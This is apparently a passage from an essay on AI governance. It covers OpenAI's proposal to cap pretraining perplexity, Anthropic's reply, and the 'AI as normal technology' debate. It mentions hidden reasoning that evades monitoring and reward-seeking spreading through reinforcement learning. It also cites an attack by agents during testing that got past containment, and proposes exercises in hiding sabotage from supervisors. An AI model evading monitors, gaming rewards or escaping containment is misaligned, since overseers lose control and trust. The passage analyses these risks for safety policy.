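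To measure progress they suggest perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had put forward eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by text it hasn't seen before. It comes from L, the average prediction error in the scaling law described earlier, which is also called the loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is

e^L

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

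OpenAI measures this on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. The first column of numbers below combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and The Rupture Brief, and the other two follow from it:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
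| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The level at which major mathematical results began | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured log-perplexity. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the held-out dataset is small.

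One advantage of perplexity as a safety measure is that it reflects what a model can do without visible reasoning, because writing out its reasoning doesn't improve its perplexity. People can't monitor this part of the model's ability by reading its reasoning. A limit on how low perplexity could go would therefore restrict hidden thinking in particular, until monitoring improved.

Perplexity is much less suitable for measuring how far AI exceeds people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people at predicting the next token and found them worse than even small language models of the time. By this measure, machines passed human level years ago, when they could barely hold a conversation. The companies would have to decide separately what perplexity was too far above human ability, and the measure's history is little help. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted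 which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

A low perplexity also doesn't guarantee correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact model of the usual design predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, it must get another sequence wrong while having very low perplexity on it. The proof doesn't show that anyone would come across such a sequence, so this objection is minor compared with the practical ones.

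Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI hasn't specified where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive, since Pachocki would tie each limit to a concrete milestone in monitoring, but the limits can't bind anyone until someone specifies those milestones.

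### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important is that it ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Anthropic's internal capability index gives Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scores of 130, 133 and 140, although their losses are nearly the same, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's models show a bigger difference:

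| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, are more capable. A limit based on loss that ruled out GPT-4.5 would have allowed both.

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that companies could change their numbers by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not the numbers. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The prediction by van der Weij and colleagues gives this concern some support, because they expect reward-seeking to spread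 in varied reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as at the frontier of open models (plausibly 35 to 75% as fast). So a limit might at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the largest companies' models, especially if a limit made them put all their effort into later training.

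Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also discusses placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Using several measures seems better than relying on perplexity, because a company could hide progress on one measure more easily than on all of them. But it brings back the problem of combining different abilities into one decision, and a company under commercial pressure may prefer whichever measure lets it continue.

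Companies can also slow down without a way to measure whether anyone has built AGI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

### AI as a normal technology

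Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this view of risk gives too much weight to what is inside the machine. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. *From AGI to ASI* treats this as a plausible alternative to its own scenarios, one in which societies can adapt without large disruptions.

They argue that an AI system can do serious harm only if people give it power, and that companies have good reasons not to hand important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable on less important ones. People can also limit a system's access, audit its actions and install ways to shut it down, as they do with other machinery. They also argue for putting many of the defences against misuse outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud,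 but an email provider can see that the same message has gone to a million strangers. They would rather make society resilient to attacks than try to stop people from getting powerful models.

Much of this is sensible whatever you think about alien minds. The UK AI Security Institute's network had no defenders, and real companies can hire them. Even researchers who worry about superintelligence accept that ordinary engineering works against some AI failures. Shah and colleagues describe, for example, a system that overloads a power line because nobody told it the line needed maintenance. They expect testing and similar precautions to handle such mistakes well, since nothing in the system is trying to evade those precautions.

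A precaution that works against a faulty machine may fail against a misaligned system that looks for a way past it. This makes the Hugging Face attack awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The attack occurred during testing, before any customer had given the agents a job. They could reply that OpenAI's containment was poor and that improving it is an ordinary engineering problem, which is a fair point if better containment keeps working as the agents improve.

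Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between the two views:

- Whether attacks succeed against people who fight back. Testers could repeat the Institute's exercise with a professional security team defending the network. If ordinary defences stopped the best models year after year, the normal-technology view would look much stronger.
- Whether harmful systems used access that people had given them. A public record of incidents could separate cases of careless permission from cases in which a system obtained access by itself.
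- Whether a good record on minor tasks predicts good behaviour on major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual approach depends on this. Researchers could test it with situations that a model can't distinguish from real use.
- Whether supervisors can keep up. One team could hide sabotage in a model's work and another could look for it, with AI tools to help. If the second team found as much each year while the models got better, people could still check work they couldn't produce themselves.

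Slow adoption alone would be weaker evidence for the normal-technology view than it might seem. Hospitals and law firms may well take decades to reorganise around AI, but an attacker targeting them needs only one capable model and can start the day they get it.
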